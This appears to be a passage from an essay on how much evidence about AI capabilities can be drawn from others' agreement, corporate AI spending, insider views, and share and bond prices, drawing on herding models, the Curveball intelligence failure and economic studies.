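| Checks it, and catches half of all mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Checks it, catches nine mistakes in ten, and wrongly rejects one true claim in ten | 90% | 10% | 9 |

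Agreement from a follower who catches half of the leader's mistakes is stronger evidence than a trial run by one of the earlier banks, which multiplied the odds by only 1.5. The value of any party's agreement therefore depends on how likely it would have been to dissent if the claim were false. Independence matters only because people who reach a view alone are often more likely to notice a mistake.

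We can ask the same question about Coady's meta-experts. If Chad would have refused to copy from a poor student, his copying from Beth is evidence that she is a good one. Barnett adds that this evidence comes from Chad's check of Beth, so someone who already knew about the check learns nothing more when Chad copies her answer.

The formula doesn't settle how much checking to expect from people we know little about. Coady extends his argument to rumours. He thinks they usually become more credible as they spread, because people tend not to repeat implausible ones. Alexandra objects that people find a rumour plausible when it fits what they already believe, so a false one can spread easily among people who share a prejudice. Workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but colleagues often know who is reliable and face consequences for passing on false rumours. Goldman likewise thinks a novice shouldn't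 presume that two experts in the same field are independent, because both have so often learned from the same person.

### One informant and a hundred reports

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more of them. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found neither. A commission led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong about almost all of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. It also found that nearly all their information about the mobile plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

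Curveball had sought asylum in Germany, where he told the intelligence service that he had worked on the plants. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out nearly 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001 without properly checking whether it was true. He had made the story up. An analyst elsewhere in the government could mistake the reports for a large body of evidence.

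When the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the plants to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he cited four sources who seemed to corroborate one another. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of them a fabricator nine months earlier and then failed to withdraw his report. Some officers at the Central Intelligence Agency doubted Curveball, but Powell did not hear of their doubts. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took, and analysts guessed that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

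An agency that only read the reports was almost as likely to agree with them if Curveball was lying as if he was honest, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Analysts who could explain away a wall were also unlikely to dissent. The belief had some basis, because Iraq had made biological weapons before 1991 and hidden them from inspectors. That history made it plausible that Iraq would want mobile plants, but it wasn't evidence that anyone had seen one. UN inspectors, who could visit suspected sites, had found none by the time the invasion began.

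### Who has tested the model?

An onlooker can apply the same question to an AI claim by sorting the parties that act on it according to what they have seen. Some have tested the model themselves, some have read other people's test results, and some have only watched others react. The onlooker has to sort them again for each claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had first-hand evidence of how models behave but only the companies' figures on AI research.

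The parties that tested the model include the developer, government testers, and firms that tried it on their own work. They would probably have noticed if the claim was false, but they may still share a source of error. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, their agreement counts as only one judgement, because they would all misjudge the same chickens. Ten laboratories that give a model the same set of questions have a similar problem. If the questions had leaked into the model's training data, all ten would report the same inflated score. Ten firms that each try the model on a different kind of work are much closer to ten separate sources.

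The developer's own tests deserve even less weight. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, but a favourable result is still weaker evidence when its source seldom publishes unfavourable ones.

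A ministry with its own engineers may find flaws in a published test that a ministry without engineers would probably miss, such as tasks that were easier than they looked. The US Federal Reserve had no access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, so the Fed's concern about the model could not count as a further test of it.

An investor who buys shares because governments seem alarmed, or a government that sets up a committee because its neighbours have, would probably have done the same if the claim were false. Such parties add the least evidence, though they can be the most numerous and visible.

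Suppose 42 parties act on one claim that a model can do a certain job. The developer's test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, after a discount for self-interest, and a government laboratory's separate test has one of 9, so together they multiply the odds that the claim is true by 13.5. Ten ministries have read the laboratory's report, and each would have caught one mistake in ten. Because they all read the same report, they probably overlook the same things, so together they may multiply the odds by not much more than 1.1, which is what one ministry would do alone. If they tended to catch different mistakes, they would multiply the odds by nearly 3. The other thirty parties are investment funds that followed the news and would have bought whether or not the claim was true, so they add nothing.

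Sceptics should be sorted by source in the same way. A hundred columnists who cite the 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers down are all relying on one experiment with older tools. A programmer who has tried this month's model on a difficult task has new evidence, whether the model succeeded or failed.

### What insiders know

Employees of the leading AI companies can use models that nobody outside has seen, because the companies test new models internally before releasing them. The companies also don't publish everything they find. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do and how risky they are.

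This is a good reason not to dismiss what insiders believe as hype or groupthink. An outsider who has tested every public model may still be behind on what AI can do, and a confident employee may have seen a better model at work. Employees' warnings are also hard to explain entirely as salesmanship. A company may gain from a reputation for powerful technology, but it is unlikely to gain when its own staff write, as these did, that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

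A thousand employees of one company count as far fewer than a thousand independent sources, because they use the same internal models, see the same test results and talk to each other every day. Agreement between the staff of two rival companies is better evidence, because each company has tested its own models, although people move between the two and read much of the same research. Employees' evidence is strongest for what their current models do. An employee who predicts what AI will do in 2030 has seen newer models than outsiders have, but is still forecasting from them.

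Outsiders have only the employees' word unless the company provides other evidence, which it can do without releasing the model. It can let a government laboratory test the model, or it can publish work by the model that anyone can check, such as a mathematical proof or a working program, regardless of how many employees believe in the model.

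## What does spending on AI reveal about what the spender believes?

A company can have good reason to spend heavily on something it thinks probably won't happen. Its spending is therefore weaker evidence of what it believes than it seems, even though a data centre costs far more than a statement from an executive.

### The lowest probability worth acting on

Suppose a firm can pay C to act on a capability claim, for example by building a data centre that will be useful only if AI can do office work unsupervised. If the claim is true, the data centre brings in B. If the claim is true and the firm stayed out, it loses L, perhaps because its customers leave for a rival. If the claim is false, the data centre earns nothing and staying out costs nothing. A firm that gives the claim a probability of p can expect

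- pB − C if it acts, and
- −pL if it stays out.

Acting is better when pB − C is greater than −pL, or when p(B + L) is greater than C. So the firm should act if

p > C / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the firm's action threshold, the lowest probability of the claim at which acting on it pays. If C is 100, B is 1,000 and the firm loses nothing by staying out, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. If staying out would cost it 500, the threshold falls to 100/1,500, or about 7%.

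Now suppose twenty firms each have a threshold of 10% and privately give the claim a 15% chance of being true. All twenty invest, although each thinks the claim is probably false. An onlooker who counts them as twenty believers is wrong about all of them. A decision not to invest can also mislead. If the data centre would bring in only 110, the threshold is 91%, and a firm that is 85% sure of the claim will not build.

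A low threshold also makes a purchase weaker evidence. Suppose a bank like those in the cascade model gives the claim a 20% chance of being true and runs a trial that is right 60% of the time. A good result raises the bank's estimate to 27%, and a bad one lowers it to 14%. If the bank's threshold is 25%, it buys only after a good result, so its purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the threshold is 10%, it buys after either result, so others can't learn anything about the result from the purchase.

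### Paying for a chance

A firm can often pay a little now for the right to decide later. Suppose a data centre costs 20 for land and a power connection and 80 for the building, and the firm will find out whether the claim is true before it has to pay the 80. It then risks 20 for a gain of 920, so the probability at which it breaks even falls from 10% to about 2%. A company that has secured land and electricity may therefore be far less confident in the claim than one that has built the data centre.

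Companies may build AI capacity now because of productivity gains that haven't happened yet. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, modelled an economy in which AI becomes more productive in sudden jumps and companies must choose how much equipment to have before they know whether another jump will come. Companies that see no chance of another jump want $1,669 billion of AI equipment. If they see a 50% chance that productivity will soon rise another 2.7 times, they want $2,966 billion, or 78% more. By the same formula, even a 10% chance would justify about 14% more. If the jump doesn't come, the companies have much more equipment than they need, even though buying it wasn't a mistake given what they knew.

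### Spending because rivals spend

Competition can make firms invest even when each expects the investment to lose money. Suppose five firms each think a claim has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, the firms that have built data centres will share a new market worth 1,000, and any firm that stayed out while others built will lose an existing business worth 800. Building costs each firm 100.

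If all five firms build, each can expect 20% of 200, minus the 100 it paid, which is a loss of 60. A firm that stays out while the other four build can expect to lose more, 20% of 800, or 160, so each firm is better off building if the others do. If nobody built, nobody would lose anything, but any one firm could expect to gain 100 by building alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. All five firms build, although they think the claim is probably false and would all be better off if none did.

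The heads of the largest AI spenders have described their choice in similar terms. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing, and that Alphabet could put any excess infrastructure to other uses. Being able to reuse infrastructure lowers the threshold further. If a firm with a 7% threshold could recover half its outlay when the claim proved false, its threshold would fall to about 3%. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly.

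Neither company has slowed down since. In January 2026 Meta said its capital spending for the year could reach $135 billion, nearly double the 2025 figure, and its shares rose almost 8% overnight (Fortune, 2026). Executives have to justify such sums to shareholders, so their explanations are not neutral evidence of their motives. But someone who only wanted to sell the technology would have little reason to mention that hundreds of billions of dollars might be wasted.

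Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, estimated how much rivalry alone could matter. In this model, households expect AI to one day replace all human labour and greatly speed up economic growth. In one version, each household gets the same share of the income from AI labour regardless of its wealth. In the other, its share depends on how wealthy it is when the AI arrives, so every household tries to get ahead by saving more, and these efforts cancel out. One-year interest rates are about 3% in the first version and between 10% and 16% in the second, even though beliefs about AI are the same in both.

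The size of that effect depends on bold assumptions, including 30% annual productivity growth after the AI arrives. Maresca also assumes that every household shares the views of forecasters who follow AI closely, while most real households probably expect life to go on much as before. The result is still a useful warning against inferring beliefs directly from financial behaviour, because a change in what people stand to lose can affect that behaviour in the same way as a change in what they believe.

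### It is safer to be wrong in company

The person who decides what to spend may also have different interests from the firm. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore their own information. This can be rational for the manager even though it is bad for society.

In a small version of their model, two managers, Ana and then Ben, decide whether to invest in AI based on a claim that starts with a 50% chance of being true. Each manager has a 50% chance of being able, and nobody, including the managers, knows who is. An able manager's private evidence is right 80% of the time, and a poor manager's is right 50% of the time. If both are able, they see the same evidence because both pick up the same real signs. Ana and Ben care only about the probability employers will assign to their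 being able once everyone knows whether the claim was true.

1. Ana's evidence is good, so she invests, and everyone can infer what she saw.
2. Ben's evidence is bad. It cancels out Ana's, so Ben thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.
3. If Ben declines, employers infer that the two saw different evidence, which means they can't both be able.
4. If the claim then turns out to be true, Ben looks bad. The chance of this combination of evidence is 0.40 if only Ana is able (0.8 × 0.5), 0.10 if only Ben is able (0.2 × 0.5) and 0.25 if neither is. These three cases were equally likely to begin with, so the probability that Ben is able is 0.10/0.75, or 13%.
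5. If the claim turns out to be false, the 0.40 and the 0.10 change places, and the probability that Ben is able is 53%. Declining therefore gives Ben an average of 33%.
6. If Ben invests, and employers expect anyone in that position to copy Ana, they learn nothing about Ben, whose reputation stays at 50%.

So Ben copies Ana. Copying would help his reputation even if employers expected him to follow the evidence. They would then put the chance that he is able at 65% if both managers were right and 46% if both were wrong. Their estimate would average 56%, mostly because they would think much less of Ben if he were the only one who was wrong.

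In the cascade model, Bank C at least thought its purchase was more likely to be right than wrong, but Ben might invest without thinking so. If Ben had further evidence that employers didn't know about, Ben would still do better to invest unless about 92% sure that Ana was wrong. An onlooker who saw Ben invest could therefore learn almost nothing about what Ben believes.

Ben has less reason to copy Ana if two able managers can make separate mistakes. Declining would then leave his reputation at 45% on average, only slightly below the 50% from copying. Real managers also care about more than their reputations, especially if they own shares in the firm. The model seems to describe a bank executive or a fund manager better than it describes Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes and is unlikely to be dismissed. Career worries can also discourage spending, since Ben would have declined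 if Ana had, whatever the evidence.

### Why governments act

For a government that fears AI, L is the harm it could prevent by acting. Suppose a rule that makes companies report AI accidents costs 1 unit and would prevent 200 units of harm if a particular danger is real. The government should adopt the rule if it thinks the probability of the danger is above 0.5%. By the same test, Burnham's new Cabinet committee could be worth its cost even if a loss of control over AI is unlikely. A worker who buys AI shares as a hedge against losing a job to AI reasons in much the same way.

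Governments also copy one another, and political scientists have studied why. Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett reviewed four explanations in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011):

- Experts and international organisations shape governments' ideas of what a good policy is.
- Powerful states and international lenders threaten sanctions or promise aid.
- Countries compete for investment and exports.
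- Governments learn from what happened elsewhere.

When a government copies a policy, its reasons affect how much an onlooker can learn from the decision. A government that has seen the policy produce good results adds some evidence that it works. One that follows expert advice adds nothing beyond the experts' evidence. A government that gives in to pressure, or matches a neighbour's tax break to keep investors from leaving, may have no opinion about the underlying claim.

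In the concluding chapter of a related book, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition, and also for emulation, in which governments follow others without clear evidence of what a policy does. They found competition most plausible where investors can directly link a policy to their returns, as with taxes and investor protections. They doubted that governments often learn the way economics textbooks describe, because this takes more information and better inference than governments can manage.

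That research is about economic policies such as privatisation, but governments have at least as much reason to imitate each other on AI, because the results of AI policy are slow to appear and hard to measure. Governments have matched each other's AI programmes before, notably in the 1980s. A government that is learning from others should drop a policy after it fails abroad, while one that is just keeping up will drop it when its rivals do. If thirty countries adopt AI strategies within two years, before any has had time to work, they can't have learned from the results.

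### What the size of the bill adds

An observer can usually learn more about what a firm believes from how much it spends on AI than from the fact that it invested, and even more from whether it could have waited.

Suppose the firm with C of 100 and B of 1,000 could wait a year, find out for free whether the claim is true, and build only if it is. The delay would reduce its gain by D. Building now is worth pB − C, and waiting is worth p(B − D − C). Building now is therefore better only if

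p > C / (C + D).

If a year's delay would cost the firm 100, it will build now only if it thinks the claim is more likely true than false. If the delay would cost 900, waiting would leave no profit, so the threshold falls back to 10%. Spending that a firm can't reverse and could easily have put off is therefore much better evidence of belief than the same spending in a race. Pichai and Zuckerberg say that delay is the greater danger, which is a reason to infer less about belief from their companies' spending.

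Companies seem to spend in line with what they say about AI. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) measured how positive US companies sounded about AI on their quarterly earnings calls, and found that the growth in capital and research spending came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This counts against the idea that optimism about AI is just talk. It is weaker evidence of sincere belief, because a company that has decided to spend billions for any reason will want to sound confident about it.

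Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and her brother Jonathan tried to calculate what the spenders must expect. She told The Capitol Forum that the scale of capital investment had prompted their study.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the companies were then only replacing it, so they must have owned about $620 billion of it. They put the five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. In their model, if AI becomes m times as productive, companies want m times as much equipment. In the first year the companies replace what has worn out and expand to the new level, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. The total is

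620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 2,452,

which gives an m of about 2.7. If AI had become less than 2.7 times as productive, the companies would be losing money on the investment. That rise alone would add about 5% to US economic output by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated in 2024, from the tasks that AI could take over, that it would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

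Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Added to US output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 2.7 comes from the spending figures. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so companies' spending does not reveal the 58%. Even the 2.7 depends partly on guesswork, because three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast or an estimate, and no company had issued formal guidance for 2027.

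Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that they estimated what managers believe about productivity, and that the managers may be wrong. A bubble would produce the same spending, and so would a race in which each company expects to win more of the market than it can. To allow for a race, they repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity was still at least 2.0 times for every company, and was 6.1 times for Oracle. Spending could also understate what managers believe, since cautious managers or companies protecting a monopoly would invest less than their beliefs justified.

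Companies can also spend the same amount while disagreeing about how likely a rise in productivity is and how large it would be. Under Wachter and Wachter's formula, a company that saw a 26% chance of a tenfold rise would want as much equipment as one that was certain of a 2.7-fold rise. An onlooker who sees only their equal budgets can't tell which company thinks the breakthrough probably won't happen and which thinks it already has.

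The budgets are still evidence, because such sums are hard to explain unless the companies see at least a fair chance of a very large change. The companies are also well informed, since the cloud companies among them rent computing power to AI developers and can see demand growing before the public does. But the five budgets are not independent judgements. The estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 rests partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips, so to that extent Amazon is acting on those two companies' forecasts.

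### How outsiders misjudged the inputs

Outsiders can't infer anything from what a company puts into AI unless they know how much it puts in. AI companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders have had to estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

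Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov halved the computing hardware in that estimate, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that since the wording was "most" models, Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

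Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That growth doesn't by itself show that the company was training gigantic models. A company also needs computers to run experiments and answer customers' requests, and its total bill doesn't show how much went on training any one model.

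The size of a training run is also not a reliable guide to what the resulting model can do. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid improvement in training methods. Companies first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model at the first stage but scored lower on the same index, 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured first-stage performance on different data, so only comparisons within one company mean much.

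People who overestimated the computation used to train Claude models therefore underestimated how much capability Anthropic got from each unit of it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and said the company now favours 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the disclosure look less self-serving, although a company also gains from a reputation for efficiency.

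## Do market prices tell us what AI can do?

Investors in AI shares lose money if they are wrong, and anyone who thinks a price is wrong can try to profit by trading against it. A market might therefore gather scattered private evidence better than banks that copy one another. But share prices depend on expected profits, so they are mainly evidence of whether AI will repay the investment, and only indirect evidence of what it can do.

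An AI company's share price can fall because AI has improved. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. Observers blamed R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). R1 had been cheap to train for its quality, and investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips than expected.

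### Why a moving price can stop a cascade

The banks in the cascade model all paid the same price, no matter how many had already bought. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) analyzes what happens when the price moves with each trade.

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, and each trader has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. A dealer sees every trade but none of the evidence, and sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far.

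The price starts at $50. The first trader has favorable evidence and buys, so the dealer raises the price to $70. The second trader also buys, and the dealer raises it to $84. The third trader has unfavorable evidence but also takes the two purchases into account, values the share at $70, and therefore sells at $84. If the price were still $50, the third trader would buy despite the unfavorable evidence, and a cascade would begin.

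The price already reflects everything earlier trades revealed. A trader's only advantage over the dealer is their own evidence, so they can profit only by acting on it. Each trade then gives everyone else new information, and the price tends towards the true value.

Herding returns when traders know something else that the dealer doesn't. Suppose a share is worth $50 unless there has been news, such as an unannounced result at an AI company, that will make the share worth either $100 or nothing. Traders know whether there has been news. The dealer thinks there is only a 20% chance of it, and knows that without news people buy and sell at random. After two purchases, the dealer suspects coincidence and raises the price only to $58. The third trader knows that both buyers acted on real evidence, so they value the share at $70 and buy it, even though their own evidence is unfavorable.

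This herd doesn't last. The run of purchases gradually convinces the dealer that there has been news, and after three more purchases the price reaches $74, which is too high for a trader with bad evidence to buy. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during herding.

Prices can be badly wrong for a while if, in addition, nobody knows how well informed the other traders are. Poorly informed traders may then mistake each other's purchases for expert opinion and copy them, and the dealer can't tell a run of copied trades from a run of well-informed ones. AI shares seem to fit this description, since onlookers seldom know which buyers have tested the models.

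### Traders in the laboratory and on the stock exchange

*Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2005) tested the theory on students in New York and London. Twelve students took turns choosing whether to buy, sell or not trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Before deciding, each privately drew a coloured chip that indicated the right value seven times in ten. In some sessions the price stayed at 50, and in others it moved after each trade, as the theory requires.

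The revealing cases were those in which purchases outnumbered sales by at least two, or the reverse, and a student's chip pointed the other way.

| What students did when their chip disagreed with the crowd | Price stayed at 50 | Price moved with each trade |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the crowd | 52% | 12% |
| Did not trade | 26% | 42% |
| Followed their own chip | 22% | 46% |

Even the 12% may not have been copying. In other sessions the students could see the current price but not the earlier trades, and 24% of them still traded against their chip in this situation.

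A moving price caused two other problems. Students often stayed out of the market, especially when the price was close to 0 or 100, so the price didn't reflect their evidence. Some also traded against both their own chip and the crowd, selling at a high price despite a good chip or buying at a low price despite a bad one. Students did this 19% of the time when they had the chance. Cipriani and Guarino found that half of the final prices were within 5 points of what they would have been if everyone had followed their chip, but 14% were more than 30 points away.

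Experienced people behave much the same way. *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2002) describes an internet experiment with more than 6,400 people, including 267 management consultants. In that experiment too, a flexible price prevented herding, while trades against the crowd distorted prices. Cipriani and Guarino later tested finance professionals in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. The professionals seldom herded when they were certain there was news. They herded more when they were uncertain, though less than the theory predicts.

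Herding is much harder to detect on a real exchange, because nobody records what traders privately knew. Fund managers do tend to buy the same shares at the same time, but they may just be reacting to the same announcement. Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, got around this by fitting a model like Avery and Zemsky's to every trade in one company's shares, Ashland Inc., during 1995. They estimated that on an average day with news, 2% of informed traders bought against their own information and 4% sold against it. More than 10% of informed traders herded into buying on 7% of the days with news, and into selling on 11% of them. The herds sometimes went in the wrong direction, according to *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015). On average, herding moved the price away from where it should have been by 4% of the share's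 expected value.

An error of 4% is far too small to explain a share that trades at double its worth. Ashland is only one company, though, and its traders in 1995 didn't have to judge whether it would transform the economy, as traders in AI shares do. That added uncertainty may make AI traders more likely to herd, ignoring their own evidence to copy each other. But if AI shares are greatly overpriced, herding is probably not the cause.

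### How a price can exceed what most investors believe

One possible reason a share price might be too high is that betting against a share is difficult. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less. The economist Edward Miller pointed out in 1977 that if short selling is hard, pessimists can only avoid the share, so optimists set the price.

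Suppose 1,000 investors have estimates of a share's value spread evenly between $50 and $150. There are 200 shares, each investor can afford one, and nobody can sell short. The 200 most optimistic investors end up with the shares, at a price of about $130, although the average estimate is $100. If people disagree more, so that estimates run from zero to $200, the price rises to about $160, though the average is still $100. Disagreement about a new technology can therefore raise share prices even if investors are, on average, no more hopeful.

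José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed in 2003 that a price can be higher than even the most optimistic investor's estimate. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $100. After news next month, one group will value it at $120 and the other at $80, but nobody knows which group will be which. Whoever owns the share will then either value it at $120 or be able to sell it for $120 to someone who does. So investors will pay up to $120 today, although none of them thinks the company's future income is worth more than $100 a share. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, the groups keep disagreeing because each is overconfident in its own information, and their disagreement also produces heavy trading.

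Both arguments depend on limits to short selling. Large listed companies such as Nvidia are fairly easy to short, so Miller's argument applies less to them than to small or newly listed firms. But a short seller's losses have no limit if the price keeps rising, and one who is right that a share is overpriced may run out of money before it falls.

Traders who plan to sell soon also have to guess what other traders will think. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose choices come closest to the average wins. A sensible contestant picks the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same.

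Franklin Allen, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2006 that when traders try to guess each other's opinions, a prominent forecast can affect the price much more than it affects what anyone privately believes, because everyone knows that everyone has seen it. Suppose there is a public forecast of what AI companies will earn, and each trader also has private evidence that is just as reliable. A trader estimating the true earnings gives each a weight of one half. A trader estimating the average opinion of the other traders gives the forecast more weight. Half of that average opinion comes from the forecast directly. The other half comes from the other traders' private evidence, which is right on average, so the trader's best guess at it is their own estimate of the true earnings, which is already half forecast. The forecast therefore gets a total weight of three-quarters. If traders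 guess at each other's guesses of the average opinion, its weight rises to seven-eighths.

Well-informed investors won't necessarily correct an inflated price, because they can often earn more by going along with it. A fund may think that a share trading at $200 is worth only $100. If the fund sees a 90% chance that the share will rise by $40 this quarter and a 10% chance that it will fall to $100, it can still expect to gain $26 per share by buying.

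Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in 2004 that hedge funds were more heavily invested in expensive technology shares than the market as a whole during the boom of the late 1990s, and sold many of them before they fell. One well-known manager, Julian Robertson, largely refused to buy technology shares and lost clients. He announced the closure of his firm, Tiger Management, in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq index peaked. An onlooker who took the hedge funds' purchases as a sign that experts believed in the companies would often have been wrong.

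### Private funding rounds

Many AI companies raise money privately before they list their shares. The resulting valuations are weaker evidence of what AI can do than market prices are, though newspapers often report them as if they were market prices.

One investor or a handful may set the price of a private company's funding round. Nobody can sell the company short, and investors who declined to take part usually say nothing, so the most optimistic bidder has even more influence than on a stock exchange. The valuation then stays the same until the next round, which may be months away, however badly the company's latest model performs.

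The headline valuation can also overstate what the investor thinks the company is worth. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a tenth of a company, which newspapers then value at $10 billion. Such investors often have a contractual right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. With that right, if the company later sells for $2 billion, the investor collects $1 billion instead of a tenth of the price, $200 million. Part of the original $1 billion paid for this protection, so the other nine-tenths of the company, which lack it, are worth less than $9 billion. A chipmaker or cloud company that invests in an AI developer may also be paying partly to gain a customer.

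Large investors in a funding round can ask to see accounts, contracts and unreleased models before they pay, which buyers of listed shares can't. But the valuation doesn't show whether any of them tested the models.

### What bond prices might reveal

To find out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, economists have looked at government bonds instead of shares. Payments on US Treasury bonds don't depend on which AI company wins or whether any makes a profit. But how much investors value a payment due in twenty years depends on whether they expect to be alive then and how rich they expect to be.

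*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that both the hopeful and the fearful view of AI should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to make them much richer have less need to save, since an extra dollar will mean less to them later. People who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save. In either case they want fewer bonds, so bond prices fall and yields, the annual returns that buyers lock in, rise.

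In a simple version of the theory,

change in real yield = γ × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of extinction,

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises yields by two points, and an extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises them by one. Uncertainty works the other way, because people who don't know how rich they will be save more as a precaution.

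When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth had not shown up in interest rates.

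### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

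Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds showed a similar pattern. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

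Andrews and Farboodi then asked whether forecasters had come to expect faster or slower AI progress around each release. They used the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecast moved to an earlier date around 17 of the releases and to a later date around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 releases where it moved earlier.

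With only 30 dates, a pattern like this could be luck. To check, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real set, and counted how often these produced moves as large as the real ones. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the series of bond yields forwards and backwards in time. The table gives the resulting probabilities for Treasury bonds and inflation-protected bonds together, corrected for the higher chance of a lucky result when many bonds are tested.

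| Releases | Trading days before and after | Chance of such a move, random dates | Chance of such a move, shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 4% | 8% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13% | 15% |
| 17 that forecasters read as good news | 15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 17 that forecasters read as good news | 30 | 4% | 12% |
| 13 that forecasters read as bad news | 15 | 98% | 100% |
| 13 that forecasters read as bad news | 30 | 74% | 100% |

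The result for good news is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one, which leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because the test needs later data. The result doesn't depend on one unusual event, such as the release of GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Its direction stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, although dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. It also held up when they allowed for economic surprises and news sentiment, and when they compared the releases with the dates of central bank meetings, inflation reports and bond auctions.

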